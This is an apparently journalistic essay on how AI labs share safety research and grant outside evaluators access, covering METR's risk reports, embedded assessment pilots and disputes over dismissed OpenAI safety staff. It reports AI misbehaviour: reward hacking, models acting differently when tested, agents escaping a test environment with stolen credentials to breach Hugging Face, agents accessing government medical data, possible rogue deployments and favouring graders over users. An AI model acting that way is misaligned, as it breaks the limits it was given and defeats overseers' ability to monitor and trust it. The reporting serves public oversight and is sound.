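Later that year, four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. At least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, as quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, Gizmodo reports.

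The DeepMind restrictions seem to have been mainly about commercial advantage, and Cunningham's team studied economics, so neither case shows that a lab suppressed alignment research. The labs do publish some unwelcome alignment results. Anthropic reported that a model trained in Anthropic's own coding environments became misaligned. Shah and Farquhar's team at Google DeepMind reported that models may behave worse when they detect that they are being tested. Gemini did so because it treated the test as one of strategic ability. But the public cannot tell from published papers how many others went unpublished, and depends largely on former employees for that information.

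### Peer review

Academics also complain that much safety research skips independent review and ignores earlier work. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle language, are frustrated. They say that newcomers to interpretability avoid academic venues and so tend to rediscover existing methods. The article also cites a critique that compares research on scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with studies from 50 years ago that claimed to have taught apes language. Most of the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected powerful AI soon and may therefore read too much into what a model does.

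Moving the research out of the companies might not fix this. Transformer makes the same charge against nonprofits and forums. Their staff often live among lab employees in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and share friends and partners with them. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. A few donors pay for much of the field. The most prominent, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, and is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers can join the Alignment Forum only if they win the trust of existing members, even if they work in alignment professionally.

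In a 2023 LessWrong post quoted by Transformer, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described why safety researchers outside academia avoid academic venues. They say that they do not know how to write machine learning papers, that they are too busy and nobody wants to, and that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, which comes close to conceding the charge that they are insular.

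There are better reasons for avoiding peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is like three years in other fields. The reviews can also be bad. Reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and so many now use ChatGPT to do the job that ICML, a major machine learning conference, has extended its ethics policy to condemn the practice.

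Peer reviewers also have limited power over research on a private model, because they can question the reasoning and the statistics but cannot rerun the experiment. Attempts to repeat a result on open models can reveal more, as the AI Security Institute's attempt did about four months after Anthropic published its work on reward hacking. Researchers can do this without a journal's involvement, but only if the company publishes the result first.

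### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Many safety researchers outside the labs worry more about evidence and decisions that never appear in a paper. They argue that if a company deploys a dangerously misaligned system, many of its staff will probably have sincerely believed, on flimsy evidence, that it was safe. Optimists may have joined earlier and gained more influence. Staff own shares in the company and work with colleagues who agree with them, and their leaders could keep bad news from them. Outsiders who examined the company's claims could point out errors, and employees who expected this scrutiny would have a reason to hold views they could defend.

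This argument is mostly a prediction. Some proponents say they do not know how bad the labs' internal reasoning is and have no egregious example. They also accept that the companies might reason more carefully as the stakes rise.

There is better evidence that companies have discouraged their staff from speaking out. Kahn reported in May 2024 that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company or mentioned the clause. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Until then, the people who knew most about how OpenAI treated its safety teams had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

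The public still depends heavily on what a company chooses to disclose. OpenAI explained why it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but Jackson points out that people have to take its word that it will fix the problems without further security breaches. Jackson also criticises the company for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

Some secrecy has a safety purpose. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish its capabilities research, which makes models better at tasks in general, to avoid speeding up AI progress. Ellen's objection supports this policy, because if research on dangerous capabilities inspires people to build them, publishing more of it could make things worse. Critics who want labs to slow down may therefore disagree with critics who want more disclosure about what a lab should publish.

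Alignment research can stay private too. Shah and Farquhar say that most of their team's work on mitigations for severe risks is unpublished, as is its experimental work on debate. That experimental work takes up most of the effort in the group that studies how people can supervise stronger AI systems, so the group's publications leave out most of what it does. They include theoretical work on debate, a study of how AI can help people check facts, and a training method that removes the incentive for some kinds of reward hacking.

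Secrecy is easier to justify for the mitigations, since the details could help someone get around them. Google DeepMind has not yet published the debate experiments, which may be unfinished. Until it does, other researchers cannot build on them or find any mistakes, unless the company lets someone from outside examine the work in confidence.

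## Giving outside researchers access inside the labs

In 2026 the labs began to let more outsiders examine private work. These arrangements are relevant to the labs' original argument because they let people use a lab's models without working there. Non-employees who have some of an employee's access, information or influence are known as partial insiders.

### What employees have

Some safety researchers break an employee's position down into five parts. Employees have access to a model's weights and activations, its training data and code, and records such as incident reports. Their resources include computing power, internal research tools and the strongest AI agents. They have information about how the company trains its models and what it plans to build next. They have some influence, which might mean writing a memo that a manager reads or being able to change the training code. They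 also work under constraints, because they sign confidentiality agreements, often own shares, and may find it awkward to criticise colleagues.

On this view, companies choose to offer model access, computing power, internal information and influence over decisions as a package, and could offer them separately. An auditor might need activations and incident reports but no say over the release date. A university group with a new training method might need compute and a model it can retrain, but not need to know the company's plans. Outsiders do best without most of the constraints that employees face, since the freedom to criticise is perhaps their main advantage over employees.

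Supporters of outside access concede that security is harder when access depends on more than whether someone is on staff, but they argue that many secure systems already distinguish several kinds of access, and that labs seem to restrict what different groups of their own staff can see. They advise outsiders to start small, for example by getting a result on open-weight models and asking a lab to repeat the experiment on a private one.

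The case for letting outsiders look inside private models is older. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) summarises a paper that Apollo wrote with researchers at MIT, Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere. The researchers argued that black-box tests, which look only at inputs and outputs, can be unreliable, rarely give a general understanding of the model, and offer little help in fixing the faults they find. Auditors with white-box access can search more efficiently for inputs that make a model fail, and can check whether it behaves well for the right reasons. Wang and colleagues got an early warning from a feature inside GPT-4o, which supports the claim that black-box tests can be unreliable.

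Companies worry that someone with access to the weights could steal them. The 2024 paper suggests having auditors work in a secure room, or giving them software that runs their analysis without letting them copy the model. These measures protect the weights but do less for secrets an auditor can remember, such as a training technique. Much of the dispute in 2026 has been about such secrets.

### METR's study of four companies

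Outside testers used to work under tight restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors could use early versions of a model and sometimes read its chain of thought. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy, much as it did for employees. In the contract excerpts OpenAI released, its confidential information includes an assessor's own results from an unreleased model.

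METR negotiated more freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR investigated whether AI agents working there could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring. An ordinary customer could not have investigated this, because the answer depended on unreleased models and the companies' own safeguards.

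The four companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the report itself. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Other terms favoured the companies more. Any company could have withdrawn partway through without METR telling the public. METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

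METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced these choices. Researchers who study open-weight models have less need for such relationships, because a developer cannot take back weights that they have already downloaded.

### The September pledges

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

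Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model can do serious harm inside a company long before release, and the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model. Apollo therefore wanted embedded assessors, who belong to outside organisations but work inside a lab, to have access equivalent to an employee's. This goes well beyond the 2024 paper because the assessors would also have to study the company.

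Two chief executives promised something similar on September 12. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports the pledge that Anthropic's Dario Amodei made in an essay. Anthropic's safety documents already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He also wrote that studying the alignment risks of 2023 models felt like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Amodei thus restated the 2023 case for working with highly capable models in the same essay in which he promised outsiders access to the company.

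Sam Altman made the other pledge, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not make all its safety information public, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it wanted outsiders to examine the information and publish reasoned conclusions. It also said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, which would free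 them from one of the constraints on employees.

METR's main assessment at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. It began in August, before the pledge, so it is not a clean test of the new terms. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. The team studied staff surveys and internal data on computing power and on released and unreleased models, but it did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models themselves.

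The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. These figures measure AI development in general rather than alignment research, but they make it more plausible that staff with the newest models could pull ahead of outsiders.

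METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind them.

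The access did allow METR to make an informed disagreement with Anthropic. It read a private version of the company's August risk report and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

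### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors also need lab employees who can explain the material they are examining. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on that investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI accused the three fired safety team members of mishandling sensitive information. The company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her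 was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

In a joint letter on October 8, the three safety researchers fired by OpenAI denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to a news site concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its latest Astra model. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

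Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the dispute from what the two sides have published. The dispute could still discourage other employees from helping assessors, particularly if they are unsure what they may share. The three researchers said OpenAI's handling of the matter was making colleagues afraid to speak up. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or limit what auditors could see.

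### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI did keep working with METR. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names METR as one of four organisations in a pilot programme. The others are Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of what each will do, and some of the assessors have published their own terms.

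| Assessor | What it will study | What it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems, and researchers who can provide context |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions saved during the run, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
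| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw chains of thought, selected tests and past transcripts |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for its six weeks on site. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, which is a serious limit because outsiders have few other ways to learn about those models. The full findings will go to a safety oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

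Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of compute, equipment and workspace. It will report which requests OpenAI declined and document its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Readers should be able to see how the restrictions affected the findings, even if they can't see all the evidence.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain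 such limits essential to the agreement.

Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. Von Arx added that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that employees are the people who "tell you what you're missing" (quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

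OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Apollo has since complained about the scope. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent a definitive finding.

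The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly meets a weaker commitment to work with independent evaluators, which OpenAI and other companies made in an accord with the White House. Compared with the contracts OpenAI described in 2025, though, Apollo and Transluce have gained the right to tell the public what they could not examine.

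### Assessing models and developing methods

Most of these programmes assess models and safeguards that lab employees have built. An assessor may find that a model deceives its users but not know how to train one that doesn't. If the pilots succeed, they will show that outsiders with access to a lab's private models can check its alignment work. They will provide less evidence about whether outsiders could develop alignment methods themselves.

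METR's study of OpenAI's reinforcement learning could still add to alignment research itself. Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's reward-hacking result on open-weight models only partly succeeded, but METR can look for misalignment in a frontier company's real training run. This would give researchers another case from a frontier lab, though it would not explain Anthropic's result.

There is also some evidence that outsiders can help develop methods. Before the pilot, Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to test training meant to prevent scheming. In another joint project, the two organisations found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. Both projects needed OpenAI's cooperation, but Apollo's researchers did not have to become OpenAI employees.

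Some experiments also need a lab's infrastructure. Before releasing its GPT-OSS models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outside assessors to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the major labs had the necessary infrastructure and expertise. The reviewers' advice led OpenAI to change the final procedure. A lab could lend outsiders its infrastructure, so the example is better evidence that such research needs a lab's resources than that it needs the lab's staff.

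Goodfire's part of the pilot is the closest to ordinary alignment research. Its interpretability researchers will help monitor and debug training and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That makes it weaker as independent oversight but a more direct test of whether people employed elsewhere can do research on a frontier model's internals. OpenAI's researchers will still be the ones who use Goodfire's findings to make the models safer.
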